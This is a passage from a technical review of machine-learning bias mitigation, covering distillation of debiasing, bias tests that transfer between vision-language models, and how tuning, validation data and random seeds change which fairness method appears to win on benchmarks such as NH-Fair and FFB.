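With standard distillation, students do worse than their teachers on both kinds of data, and the gap is larger on the hard data. Cheng and colleagues conclude that distillation undermines debiasing. The right half of the table suggests a milder conclusion for the average case. A network of the student's size trained without a teacher does about as well on hard data as the student, so much of the 7.3-point gap is due to the student's smaller size. The student gains little of the teacher's extra robustness, but it also loses little compared with training without a teacher.

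On images, distillation sometimes substantially hurt performance on the worst group. The smallest students averaged 7.5 points lower on that group than networks of the same size without a teacher when the teacher was the second-largest size, and 1.9 points lower when it was the largest. On text, the difference stayed within one point in either direction.

Cheng and colleagues also report that the gap between ordinary and hard data differs by 12.7 points between teachers and students. This is inconsistent with the average differences in the two scores, 5.1 and 7.3 points, so the separate scores are safer evidence. The gap can differ by at most the sum of those differences, 12.4 points, and if both scores fall, it widens by only 2.2.

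Students learned best from teachers close to their own size. For the smallest students under ERM, replacing a medium teacher with the next size up increased the difference in that gap from 6.5 to 8.1 points, although those figures may have the problem just described. The smallest students' predictions also agreed less with their teachers' predictions as teacher size increased. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a small network lacks the capacity to imitate a much larger one, and that the distillation and debiasing objectives may interfere with each other.

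Some students, however, correctly classified hard examples that their teachers got wrong. Two of the text methods, KernelWhitening and WeakLearner-PoE, were especially sensitive to network size and random seed. A student could also become more vulnerable to one bias but less vulnerable to another, so a single test after distillation may miss a loss of robustness.

Better data gave the largest improvement of the three remedies. For images, this meant training both teacher and student on sets with equal groups, which reduces the bias that either could learn. Distilling through the sizes one step at a time, which is closer to repairing distillation itself, recovered 1.4 of the 7.3 points. All of this evidence concerns transfer between sizes within a family, so it does not establish whether a convolutional student could learn robustness from a transformer.

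### Bias tests made for another model

Tests of bias seem to transfer more readily than mitigation does. *DeepBias* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests large vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Each test pairs a picture of a person with a question the picture can't answer, such as whether the person committed a crime. The right answer is always "can't tell", and accuracy is how often the model gives it. One language model writes questions that a chosen target tends to get wrong, and another rewrites them over several rounds based on the target's answers.

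Li and colleagues then gave the finished questions to other models unchanged:

| Questions written for | Model tested | Accuracy on first questions | Accuracy on final questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | InternVL3-8B | 91.4% | 46.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 88.5% | 31.1% |
| InternVL3-8B | InternVL3-38B | 98.2% | 78.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.0% | 40.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B | 91.3% | 39.3% |
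| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 95.8% | 88.5% |

Each of the two small models did worse on the questions written for the other model than that model did, so the questions exploit weaknesses that the two families share. The larger models did much better. Declining to judge is always correct here, so some of their advantage could come from a greater general tendency to decline. Testing them on similar questions with clear answers would show whether it does.

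## How far do tuning, model selection and random seeds decide the winner?

Several of the rankings so far might have been different with other settings, validation data or random seeds. Changing any of these can reverse the order of two methods with similar scores, and can shift a method's score by nearly ten points when minority groups are very small.

Three steps usually lie between training and a published score:

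1. Search: researchers train the method with several combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, the weight decay (an L2 penalty) and the method's own coefficients.
2. Selection: they score each network on validation data, which they keep out of training, and choose the best combination. Often they also choose the epoch (pass over the training data) at which to stop.
3. Repetition: they train the chosen combination with several seeds and average the test scores.

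In their main comparison, Shrestha and colleagues tried three learning rates with four strengths of weight decay for each method, then used the best of these 12 combinations while tuning the method's own settings. ERM has no settings of its own, so it got fewer runs than the other methods.

### Choosing with different validation data

The network with the best validation score may not be the best one in use if the groups have different shares in the two. To measure how much this matters, Shrestha and colleagues changed the weight of each group in the validation score:

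Acc(α) = Σ p(g)^α × Acc(g) / Σ p(g)^α

Here p(g) is group g's share of the training data, Acc(g) is the accuracy in that group, and both sums run over all groups. When α is 1, each group counts in proportion to its share, which gives ordinary accuracy on data with the same bias as the training set. When α is 0, all groups count equally, which gives unbiased accuracy. When α is −1, each group's weight is inversely proportional to its share, so the rarest group counts most.

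Suppose that on CelebA one network is right for 45% of blond men and 96% of every other group, while a second is right for 85% of blond men and 90% of the others. With the group shares given earlier, the scores are:

| α | Weight of blond men | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03% | 96.0% | 90.0% |
| 1 | 1% | 95.5% | 90.0% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 93.1% | 89.7% |
| 0 | 25% | 83.3% | 88.8% |
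| −1 | 89% | 50.4% | 85.5% |

Anyone who selects by ordinary validation accuracy would discard the network that is 40 points better on blond men.

For each method, Shrestha and colleagues trained nine networks, combining learning rates of 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001 with weight decays of 0.1, 0.001 and 0.00001. They selected the best network at each of seven values of α from −1 to 2 and compared the selected networks' test accuracies.

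On CelebA, changing α generally affected accuracy on blond men more than accuracy on the other groups, especially for Upweighting, Group DRO and RUBi. These three methods beat ERM by seven to eight points in the main comparison, but selection there used unbiased accuracy, so someone who selects by ordinary accuracy may not get that gain. *Learning Not to Learn* and *Invariant Risk Minimization* varied least, but neither improved on ERM. Their stability may only mean that the penalty had little effect at any setting.

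LfF's accuracy varied widely on blond men and on the other groups, and Shrestha and colleagues could not reproduce its published result. With q at the published value of 0.7, LfF reached 86% on the rarest group but had low accuracy on the rest. The best unbiased accuracy came at q = 0.1 and was still below ERM's. LfF deliberately biases its first network, but only slightly at q = 0.1, where an example whose correct class is given probability 0.1 keeps 79% of its usual influence, compared with 20% at q = 0.7. The best setting therefore nearly removes the deliberate biasing that produced LfF's gain on coloured digits. Since the CelebA results come from single runs, some of the discrepancy with the published result may be due to chance.

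On Biased MNIST, every method did best with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.00001. Upweighting and Group DRO had needed much stronger weight decay in Sagawa and colleagues' CelebA experiments. A setting recommended for one dataset can therefore put the same method at a disadvantage on another.

### One setup for every method, or a search for each

In 2023, Han and colleagues built a benchmark, FFB, to standardise comparisons of mitigation methods. It uses the same training settings for every method and varies only the seed and the strength of the mitigation. In their tests, HSIC, a method that penalises statistical dependence on the sensitive attribute, had the best overall trade-off between fairness and accuracy. HSIC estimates this dependence from the similarities between pairs of examples in a batch, the set of examples used for one update.

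Ganesh, Gohar and colleagues (2024), in *Different Horses for Different Courses*, argue that a single setup can favour some methods over others. They reused FFB's code and its seven tabular datasets: Adult, KDD Census, COMPAS, German, Bank Marketing, and the income and employment tasks from the ACS census data. The sensitive attribute was age for German and Bank Marketing and race for the others. They compared seven methods:

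- DiffDP, DiffEOdd and DiffEOpp, which add a gap between groups to the loss (in demographic parity, equalized odds and true positive rate respectively)
- PRemover, which penalises the information that predictions carry about the sensitive attribute
- HSIC
- LAFTR and AdvDebias, another adversarial method

The experiments used seven combinations of batch size, learning rate and network for each dataset. On Adult, batches had 128, 1,024 or 4,096 examples, the learning rate was 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, and the perceptron had one, two or four hidden layers. Each method also had three mitigation strengths, which made 21 configurations per method on each dataset, all run for 150 epochs with different seeds.

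No method won consistently on Adult. HSIC had a better trade-off than DiffDP and PRemover at FFB's setting, but they matched or beat it at others. With the largest batches and the highest learning rate, most of the methods that had done well elsewhere failed to converge, while AdvDebias and LAFTR, which had not stood out before, had good fairness scores.

The ranking also changed between datasets. HSIC was not the clear winner on the two small datasets, COMPAS and German, where training used small batches. Ganesh and colleagues suggest that small batches give HSIC too few pairs for a good estimate. A batch of 8 has 28 pairs, while a batch of 1,024 has more than 500,000. LAFTR did poorly on most datasets but well on COMPAS, perhaps because COMPAS has the fewest input features after FFB's preprocessing. Both explanations are plausible but untested, and the datasets differ in many other ways.

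They then kept only each method's Pareto front, the runs that no other run of the same method beat on both fairness and accuracy. Several methods were competitive on almost every dataset, and all seven were competitive on the German dataset. They conclude from this that most methods perform comparably once each has its own search.

The evidence that results depend on settings is stronger than the evidence that the methods perform equally well. The paper shows the variation in fairness in scatter plots and gives no overall figure for its size, so calling the methods "comparable" is a judgement from the plots. A Pareto front also includes lucky seeds, so the results it shows for a method may be better than what a user would get by choosing a model on validation data.

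Among models with accuracy similar to ERM's on Adult, 17% of people received different predictions from different ERM models, compared with 28% for HSIC, 30% for DiffDP and 47% for AdvDebias. On COMPAS, the figure was 93% even for ERM. Adding more models to the comparison can only raise these percentages, so they are a rough guide to how arbitrary each method is.

A shared setup still has advantages. It takes little compute, is easy to repeat, and prevents researchers from tuning their own method more than its rivals. It also suits users who don't have the resources to tune. But researchers don't know in advance whether a setting favors some methods, and FFB's large batches probably helped HSIC.

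Equal tuning budgets address much of both objections. Every method gets the same number of runs, the same validation data and the same selection rule, but uses its own best setting. Researchers then can't favour their own method with extra runs, and no method has to use settings that suit another.

The winner can still depend on how many hyperparameter settings researchers try. Suppose method A reaches 80% worst-group accuracy at half of all settings, method B reaches 85% at a tenth of them, and both score 60% otherwise. If researchers try three random settings for each method and can identify the best, they can expect 77.5% from A and about 67% from B. With 21 settings each, they can expect about 80% from A and 82% from B.

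Methods given the same number of runs can also use different amounts of computing time. On KDD Census, one run took about 10 minutes with HSIC and 7 with DiffDP, so 21 runs of HSIC take about as long as 31 of DiffDP. A method with three coefficients, such as LAFTR, also has more combinations to search than a method with one. Researchers must choose which values to try, and a poor range can handicap a method however many runs it gets.

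### Two validation images per group

A larger search can even do harm if there are too few validation data to tell good networks from bad ones. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested this with scarce, strongly biased data. Eight of their nine datasets had 800 training images and 200 validation images. Each minority group made up 1% of both sets, or eight training images and two validation images. The ninth dataset, microscope images of ovarian follicles, was less extreme.

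They trained one ResNet-18 per dataset by ERM and applied five correction methods to each. Earlier sections covered DFR and Group DRO. P-ClArC finds a direction in the network's internal representation that corresponds to the spurious feature and removes that direction. RR-ClArC uses the same kind of direction but fine-tunes the network with a penalty on its sensitivity to it.

CFKD (counterfactual knowledge distillation) alters images so that the network changes its decision. A teacher then judges whether the true class has changed. If it hasn't, CFKD adds the altered image to the training set with its original label. In effect, this creates new examples for the minority groups.

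The table averages their results over the nine datasets, with correct group labels for every method that needs them.

| Method | Settings searched | Mean unbiased accuracy | Datasets where it was best |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | None | 64.7% | 0 |
| DFR | None | 68.8% | 1 |
| Group DRO | Weight decay | 71.3% | 0 |
| P-ClArC | Layer of the network and ways to find the direction | 75.2% | 0 |
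| RR-ClArC | As for P-ClArC, plus the strength and form of the penalty | 78.9% | 2 |
| CFKD | Mostly defaults | 84.1% | 6 |

CFKD's lead is large, but the test conditions favoured it. Its teacher, which stood in for a human expert, was a network trained on balanced data, and no other method had access to that information. DFR had to reuse training images, as few as 32, that the network mostly classified perfectly already, although Kirichenko and colleagues recommend separate data. Group DRO normally trains a network from scratch, but here it started from a biased one. Bender also helped develop CFKD, so a replication by other researchers would be useful.

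Delzer and Bender's evidence on model selection depends less on these choices. They selected models for every method except CFKD by unbiased accuracy on the validation set. For P-ClArC on one version of CelebA hair colour, the validation score was highest when they applied the correction at the first layer, but test accuracy was highest at the sixth. On the follicle images, the selected P-ClArC model reached 76.6% test accuracy, but changing only how the direction was found would have given 81.1%.

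Small changes in the group labels also had large effects on scores. On one version of a synthetic dataset of coloured squares, P-ClArC scored 85.2% with the true group labels and 76.2% with labels from an automatic clustering tool, although at least 98% of the tool's labels in each group were correct. Delzer and Bender attribute this gap mostly to unreliable model selection.

Model selection fails because the validation score depends heavily on a few minority images. For example, a validation set might have groups of 98, 2, 2 and 98 images, with each group counting for a quarter of the score. One more correct image then raises the score by 12.5 points in a minority group but by only about 0.26 points in a majority group, a 49-fold difference.

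Now compare a good network, right for 80% of a minority group in general, with a poor one that is right for only 40%. Their chances on two validation images, if errors are independent, are:

| Images right | Good network | Poor network |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 16% |
| 1 | 32% | 48% |
| 0 | 4% | 36% |

The poor network gets more images right than the good one 8% of the time, and the two tie 27% of the time. If researchers break ties with a coin toss, they choose the poor network about 21% of the time. With 20 validation images, they choose it less than 1% of the time. But 20 images are too few to detect smaller differences reliably, since researchers would choose a network with 80% accuracy over one with 85% about a third of the time.

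Longer searches make this worse. The chance that at least one poor network gets both images right is 16% with one candidate, 58% with five and almost 100% with 50. These figures are only approximate because all candidates are tested on the same two images, which makes their results correlated. If both images happen to be easy, many poor networks will get them right.

Delzer and Bender suggest that Group DRO and DFR gave more consistent results partly because these methods had few settings to search. However, Delzer and Bender also chose the best epoch by validation score, and Group DRO often ran for several hundred epochs. They therefore chose from many more Group DRO networks than settings, although networks from neighbouring epochs are probably similar.

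### Seeds and data order

Even with fixed settings and plenty of validation data, two runs of the same method can differ in fairness. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, separated the effect of the network's random starting weights from that of the random order of the training examples. They trained small perceptrons by ERM on census income data, with 50 runs in each condition, and measured the odds gap between men and women.

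The fairness scores of runs with the same data order but different starting weights rose and fell together from epoch to epoch, with an average correlation of 0.94. The correlation was only 0.04 for runs with the same starting weights but different data orders. The pattern was similar on employment data and on CelebA, where the perceptron used features from a pretrained ResNet-50. Overall performance, measured by the F1 score, varied much less than fairness. Fairness also varied between runs that used mitigation methods.

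The variation comes mainly from small groups. High-income women were the smallest group in the income data, and the share of them whose predicted label changed at least once late in training was almost twice that of any other group. The most recent training updates affect fairness scores the most. When Ganesh and colleagues trained networks with different histories on the same final batches, the networks' fairness scores converged within one epoch.

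They then reordered the data so that the last batches contained equal numbers of women with high and low incomes. One epoch in this order brought ERM's fairness close to that of established mitigation methods. An unplanned order is unlikely to help this much, but the experiment shows that order alone can improve fairness as much as a mitigation method can.

This also affects the choice of epoch. Fairness scores from epochs 100 to 300 of a single run had nearly the same distribution as scores from 200 separate runs, so Ganesh and colleagues propose estimating seed variation from the epochs of one run, which takes much less compute. Choosing the fairest of 200 epochs is therefore much like choosing the fairest of 200 runs. The chosen network may really be fairer, but the gain may not recur when someone trains a network with the same method again. The single-run estimate needs checking on larger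 networks, because all of these experiments trained small perceptrons.

In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a much larger model, for speech recognition, at several levels of audio compression and with several seeds. They measured the gap in word error rate between ethnic groups, divided by the overall error rate. In a balanced comparison of three compression levels and three seeds, the seed accounted for 85.3% of the variation in this gap and compression for 8.3%. For gaps by age and gender, compression accounted for about 90%.

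Ordinary validation would have missed the problem. Over six seeds, the error rate varied by 0.04 points on data like the training data, but by 8.57 points on more varied speakers. The seed mattered less with 960 hours of more diverse training speech than with 460 hours. Compression is a design choice, not a mitigation method, so these percentages don't carry over to the classifiers discussed here, but the same way of judging a difference still applies.

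If σ is the standard deviation of a score across seeds, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2 × σ. About 95% of the differences due to chance alone are then smaller than

1.96 × √2 × σ ≈ 2.77 × σ

For the ethnicity gap, σ was 0.108, so two single runs had to differ by more than 0.30 to be distinguishable from seed noise. With n seeds per method, this threshold falls by a factor of √n. To detect a true difference d four times out of five, each method needs about 15.7 × σ²/d² seeds. One of the accent measures would have needed 94 seeds. Ginjala and colleagues warn that estimates of σ from six runs give only the order of magnitude.

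The same test can be applied to recent results on bias mitigation. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, used one optimiser for all methods, took the last epoch and reported the spread over three seeds on most datasets. When two methods have different spreads, the threshold becomes 1.96 × √((σ₁² + σ₂²)/n). For DFR and Group DRO, this gives:

| Dataset | DFR, worst group | Group DRO, worst group | Difference | Threshold |
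|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 92.2% ± 0.2 | 86.3% ± 1.4 | 5.9 | 1.6 |
| UrbanCars | 86.9% ± 1.0 | 80.5% ± 1.6 | 6.4 | 2.1 |
| CelebA | 89.9% ± 0.1 | 87.6% ± 3.8 | 2.3 | 4.3 |

DFR's lead is larger than the variation between seeds on Waterbirds and on UrbanCars, a set of car images with two spurious features, but not on CelebA. The thresholds for this comparison are too low with only three seeds, but a stricter test gives the same result on all three datasets. Using the last epoch rules out a lucky choice of epoch, but the shared optimiser may still suit one method better than the other.

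Methods with more random steps can vary more between seeds. Alavi's method looks for spurious features in the network's mistakes, edits the images to change those features, and retrains on the edited images. When generative models made the edits, worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars ranged from 64.8% to 76.8% over three seeds. JTT, an older method that upweights examples an earlier network got wrong, averaged 71.2%, so a single run of Alavi's method could have scored well above or well below JTT's average.

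Some methods hardly depend on the seed. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) tested a correction applied to the output of an early warning system. The only random step was fitting a logistic regression. Over 20 seeds, the correction for age changed 86 predictions in 19 runs and 87 in the other. The correction for residency changed 706 predictions every time, all for international people. The method picks the group to correct by its size in the dataset, so the seed can't change the direction of the correction. More seeds would add little to a comparison that includes this method, but its stability doesn't show that it corrects the right group.

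## Do mitigation methods beat a well-tuned ordinary classifier?

Mitigation methods rarely beat well-tuned ordinary training (ERM) if they must leave no group worse off. Tan and colleagues compared 13 methods with a carefully tuned ERM baseline on seven image datasets, and only RandAugment improved on it for both groups every time. RandAugment distorts the training images at random, without regard to group. Mitigation methods do better in benchmarks that allow some loss of accuracy in return for parity, or that score methods on the rarest combination of group and label.

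### The no-harm criterion

Tan and colleagues named their benchmark NH-Fair after the no-harm criterion. A classifier meets this criterion if, for every group,

its average loss in the group ≤ ERM's average loss in the group

The criterion rules out levelling down, which matters most in fields such as medicine, where diagnosing one group less accurately doesn't help another. It doesn't require the gap between groups to narrow.

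A poorly trained baseline is easy to beat, so the team gave every method, including ERM, 100 to 200 tuning runs on each dataset. The runs varied the optimiser (the rule for updating the weights), the learning rate, the weight decay and the method's own settings. Every network was a pretrained ResNet-18. Each published score averages five runs, and the whole benchmark took more than 10,000 GPU hours.

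In the first of two model selection stages, Tan and colleagues chose the ERM baseline. They took the best accuracy that any ERM network reached in each group, combined these into an ideal point, and kept the network closest to it. For example, suppose three ERM networks have percentage accuracies of (90, 80), (88, 84) and (86, 85) in the two groups. Their distances from the ideal point, (90, 85), are 5, √(2² + 1²) ≈ 2.2 and 4, so the second network becomes the baseline.

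The second stage sorted each method's networks into four zones around that baseline, using validation data:

- Optimal: both groups do better. The network with the smallest gap wins.
- Sub-optimal: the worse-off group gains and the better-off group loses. Again the smallest gap wins.
- Degradation: both groups do worse. The network closest to the baseline wins.
- Unwanted: the better-off group gains and the worse-off group loses. These networks are never chosen.

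A method is represented by a network from the first of these zones that contains one.

The groups are defined only by the sensitive attribute, not by the label. The classifiers predict wavy hair, with images grouped by sex (CelebA); gender, grouped by white or non-white (UTKFace); ethnicity, by gender (FairFace); whether a face is visible, by gender (Facet); malignant skin conditions, by age (HAM10000) and by skin tone (Fitz17k); and bird type, by background (Waterbirds). For the two medical datasets, the score is the AUC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random malignant image above a random benign one.

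### Tuning the baseline

Tan and colleagues tried several optimisers, batch sizes and network depths for ERM to find out which of these choices matters most, and measured how far the average scores spread across the options. The choice of optimiser produced the largest spread in 23 of 35 combinations of dataset and metric. On CelebA, using Adam instead of SGD widened the accuracy gap from 6.8 to 7.9 points. On Fitz17k, AdamW raised the worse-off group's AUC to 90.5%, from 88.4% for the baseline.

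The optimiser search in the main comparison covered only SGD and Adam. With AdamW, ERM would have scored higher for the worse-off group on Fitz17k than 12 of the 13 methods did, so changing the optimiser would have helped more than using most of the methods. But the methods might have gained just as much from AdamW, so this doesn't settle whether they beat ERM.

The team recommends focusing tuning on the optimiser, its learning rate and the choice of pretrained weights. Pretraining generally raised accuracy, including for the worse-off group, but did not consistently narrow the gap between groups. It helped most on small datasets such as Fitz17k.

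Depth, batch size and weight decay mattered less on average, with exceptions. Replacing ResNet-18 with ResNet-50 raised the worse-off group's accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.2% to 88.5%, while raising the batch size from 32 to 1,024 lowered AUC on Fitz17k from 90.6% to 87.0%. Adding weight decay changed most of ERM's fairness scores by less than half a point. This may not hold for Group DRO, which has needed strong weight decay to beat ERM on CelebA. The search stopped at a weight decay of 0.01, a tenth of the largest value Shrestha and colleagues tried, so it may have underestimated Group DRO.

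### Thirteen methods against the baseline

The zones on the test sets show how often each method's chosen networks kept their promise. Each row counts datasets.

| Method | How it works | Both groups better | Only worse-off group better | Both groups worse | Only better-off group better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RandAugment | Rotates, shifts or otherwise changes training images at random | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
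| FSCL | Draws together the representations of one class across groups | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Bias Mimicking | Samples every class with the same mix of groups | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Mixup | Blends images from different groups, along with their labels | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| LAFTR | Trains the encoder against an adversary | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Resampling | Draws examples more evenly across groups | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
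| DFR | Refits the last layer on balanced data | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| MCDP | Penalises the largest local difference between the groups' scores | 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Decoupled classifiers | Trains one classifier per group | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Group DRO | Weights the group with the highest loss | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| OxonFair | Adjusts the outputs of a trained classifier | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| GapReg | Adds a parity gap to the loss | 0 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
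| FIS | Adds the training examples it estimates to be most useful | 0 | 0 | 6 | 1 |

OxonFair can't handle FairFace's seven classes, which leaves 90 combinations of method and dataset. Both groups did better than under ERM in 29 of these combinations and worse in 39.

The methods looked better in validation than in the test. DFR had networks in the optimal zone on all seven datasets in validation but on only two in the test, and FSCL fell from six to four. A search for any network better than a fixed baseline will find some that are better by luck. DFR also normally fits its last layer on validation data, so its validation score partly measures how well it fits examples already used to train it.

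The selection rule can also make a method look worse. On HAM10000, the Group DRO network with the smallest validation gap scored 84.0% for the worse-off group in the test, below ERM's 84.7%. When the team instead picked the Group DRO network with the highest overall validation score, the worse-off group reached 85.2%, and the better-off group also did better than under ERM. Whether Group DRO passes the no-harm test on this dataset therefore depends on the selection rule. The difference is well within the noise, since the worse-off group's score varied by two to three points between runs.

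To compare methods across datasets, Tan and colleagues ranked them on each dataset and averaged the ranks. A Friedman test checks whether the average ranks differ more than chance would allow, and a Nemenyi test then gives the difference that two methods need:

critical difference = q × √(k(k + 1) / 6N)

Here k is the number of methods, N is the number of datasets, and q is a constant that grows with k. Without OxonFair, k is 13, including ERM. At the 5% significance level q is about 3.31, so the critical difference is 3.31 × √(182/42) ≈ 6.9 places. In accuracy, RandAugment has an average rank of 3.0, ERM 6.1 and FIS 11.0. RandAugment is significantly better than FIS, but no method differs significantly from ERM in accuracy or in any of the other four metrics. MCDP comes closest, with an average rank for demographic parity about six places better than ERM's.

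This is only weak evidence that the methods are equally good, because seven datasets are few for such a test. RandAugment was more accurate than ERM on all seven, yet the rank test finds no significant difference between them. If the two were equally good, one would beat the other on all seven datasets only once in 64 times by chance. Such a streak is less surprising when 12 methods are compared, but a test that can't detect it would miss many real improvements.

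Facet provides little evidence for or against any method. About 67% of its images have the more common label, and ERM's accuracy is 67.6%, so the network hardly beats a classifier that always gives that label. The gap between men and women may then mostly reflect how often each label applies to them. LAFTR's higher average of 70.7% may be due to a single run. Its standard deviation is 7.5 points, compared with less than one for most other methods, which is consistent with four runs near 67% and one near 85%.

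### Parity at a price

A method can fail the no-harm criterion and still offer a trade-off that many people would accept. On CelebA, GapReg raised the equalized odds score from 81.9% to 93.9% and lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 85.6%. Accuracy fell for both groups, from 83.8% to 83.2% for the worse-off group and from 90.5% to 89.1% for the better-off group. The accuracy gap narrowed only because the better-off group lost more.

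Whether a twelve-point gain in equalized odds justifies losing one point of accuracy depends on the use, but a mitigation method should at least offer a better trade-off than changing predictions at random. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested this in *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, using Fairea, a naive baseline from earlier work. Fairea takes the original classifier's predictions and replaces a random share of them with the most common label, which shrinks the differences between groups but usually lowers accuracy.

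GapReg does much better than replacing some of ERM's predictions with a constant. About 68% of the people in CelebA don't have wavy hair, so always predicting "not wavy" would be about 68% accurate. Shrinking ERM's equalized odds gap from 18.1 points to GapReg's 6.1 this way would mean replacing about two thirds of its predictions with "not wavy", which would lower its accuracy to about 74%. GapReg reached the same gap with 85.6% accuracy.

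Many methods did less well in the study by Chen and colleagues, who tested 17 on eight tasks from tabular datasets such as Adult. They used three traditional models and four small neural networks, and repeated each combination 50 times. Fairness improved significantly in 46% of cases, and performance fell significantly in 53%. Both became worse in 25%. The most successful method beat the others in 30% of cases. The traditional models kept their default settings, so the study measures what a method adds to an untuned classifier. It also predates some methods in NH-Fair, such as MCDP and OxonFair.

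High parity scores can be misleading, especially on the medical datasets. On HAM10000, MCDP scored above 99% on both demographic parity and equalized odds, but its AUC was 83.0%, compared with 88.4% for ERM. Only 14% of the images are malignant, so a classifier that labels almost nothing malignant would get nearly perfect parity and be useless for diagnosis. The AUC doesn't show whether MCDP does this, because it depends only on how the classifier ranks the images, not on the threshold for labeling them malignant.

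### RandAugment helps both groups without closing the gap

Tan and colleagues conclude that RandAugment consistently improves parity without reducing accuracy. Their results support the claim about accuracy better than the claim about parity. In the table below, the better-off group's score is the worse-off group's average plus the average gap.

| Dataset | Worse-off group: ERM | Worse-off group: RandAugment | Better-off group: ERM | Better-off group: RandAugment | Change in gap (points) |
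|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 83.8% | 83.9% | 90.5% | 90.7% | +0.04 |
| UTKFace | 91.8% | 92.2% | 94.0% | 94.5% | +0.08 |
| FairFace | 66.3% | 67.7% | 67.2% | 69.1% | +0.57 |
| Facet | 64.3% | 64.9% | 68.6% | 68.7% | −0.53 |
| HAM10000 | 84.7% | 84.7% | 88.8% | 89.7% | +0.88 |
| Fitz17k | 88.4% | 90.2% | 91.3% | 92.7% | −0.41 |
| Waterbirds | 84.2% | 84.5% | 87.1% | 87.7% | +0.27 |

RandAugment met the no-harm criterion on all seven datasets but narrowed the accuracy gap on only two, Facet and Fitz17k. The criterion compares each group only with itself under ERM, so a method can meet it even when the gap between groups widens. On FairFace, for example, the worse-off group gained 1.4 points and the better-off group gained 1.9.

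Neither the narrowing nor the widening of the gap is firmly established, because with five runs each, none of the seven changes exceeds the 95% threshold for seed noise. On FairFace, for example, the change is 0.57 points and the threshold is 0.70. The worse-off group's gain exceeds its threshold only on FairFace and Fitz17k. Results on other parity measures are also mixed, with equalized odds improving on four datasets and demographic parity on five.

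RandAugment ignores the sensitive attribute, so it could equally count as a better version of ERM. The baseline used only random horizontal flips, and a wider search over ordinary augmentations would have found RandAugment's gains and given the mitigation methods a stronger baseline to beat. However, the team had to adapt RandAugment by removing its colour changes, which could have altered skin tone.

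RandAugment might also work well alongside a mitigation method. On UTKFace, Group DRO alone scored 91.4% for the worse-off group, slightly below ERM's 91.8%. With RandAugment, it scored 92.2% and had an accuracy gap of 1.6 points, versus 2.3 for ERM. But on HAM10000, the same combination did worse than ERM for the worse-off group.

### Large models without task training

A model trained on far more varied data might not need mitigation. Tan and colleagues tested this with 12 vision-language models from 2024 and 2025. They did not train the models on the datasets, and only asked them questions such as whether the person in the photo has wavy hair. The table shows the average accuracy gap over the five non-medical datasets, with average accuracy in brackets.

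| Family | Smallest model | Middle model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 (7, 13 and 34 billion parameters) | 3.9 (68.2%) | 5.7 (69.9%) | 7.3 (70.8%) |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7, 32 and 72 billion) | 2.9 (77.4%) | 7.7 (72.7%) | 3.4 (78.4%) |
| Gemma 3 (4, 12 and 27 billion) | 10.5 (67.3%) | 2.1 (73.5%) | 3.2 (75.8%) |
| Llama (3.2 with 11 and 90 billion, 4 Scout with 109 billion) | 10.1 (74.5%) | 11.1 (76.0%) | 5.1 (78.7%) |

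On the same five datasets, the ERM baseline averages a gap of 3.4 points and an accuracy of 79.9%. A ResNet-18 trained for each task was therefore about as fair and accurate as the best of these much larger models. The comparison disadvantages the large models because they can't learn a dataset's conventions, such as how much curl counts as wavy. It may also favor them, because some of the test images could have been in their training data.

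Larger models were usually more accurate, but their gaps followed no steady trend. LLaVA's gap nearly doubled as the model grew. The team concludes that the choice of model family matters more than size, which is consistent with the results for LLaVA and Llama 3.2. Gemma is an exception, since its gap fell by more than eight points between the smallest and the middle model, mostly because of its results on CelebA and Waterbirds.

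The wording of the question can greatly change the measured gap. On CelebA, Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters had a gap of 1.8 points with the original question and 23.6 points with a paraphrase, even though the paraphrase raised its accuracy from 66% to 75%. Most rewordings had much smaller effects, but a gap measured with one question is a poor basis for choosing between two models.

Two existing methods for debiasing CLIP, an older model, didn't help much. One reduced its gap on CelebA from 16.0 points to 15.6, and the other reduced it to 13.7.

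### Why other benchmarks reach other verdicts

*FFB* (Han, Chi and colleagues, 2024) is more favourable to mitigation methods because it treats parity as a goal to weigh against accuracy. It covers 45,079 experiments on tabular, image and text data and expresses each result as a fraction of ERM's. With most methods, stronger mitigation reduced the gap in positive predictions further but usually lowered accuracy somewhat. HSIC had the best overall trade-off but did less well on images. Results for adversarial debiasing were scattered, with no clear relation between its strength setting and its fairness. Fairness also varied more than accuracy during training on tabular and image data.

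A method can't show much benefit where ERM is already fair. Han and colleagues trained ERM ten times on each combination of dataset and sensitive attribute, and judged 7 of 29 combinations unsuitable for fairness research because the bias was too small. For example, when ERM predicted whether people had moved house, its rate of positive predictions differed by only 0.2 points between men and women. But whether a task looks fair depends on the metric. They also rejected an employment prediction task where the difference in positive predictions was 0.6 points but the equalized odds gap was 10.8, larger than in an income task they recommend.

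Some benchmarks can't answer the question at all because they leave out ERM. Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues (2025), in *VB-Mitigator*, compared 12 methods over five seeds, with groups defined by both attribute and label. Here are the worst-group accuracies of five of them:

| Method | CelebA (hair colour) | Waterbirds | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAdd | 89.0% | 94.0% | 84.6% |
| Domain Independent | 84.9% | 91.6% | 86.1% |
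| MAVias | 84.9% | 95.9% | 80.8% |
| LfF | 58.6% | 94.4% | 46.9% |
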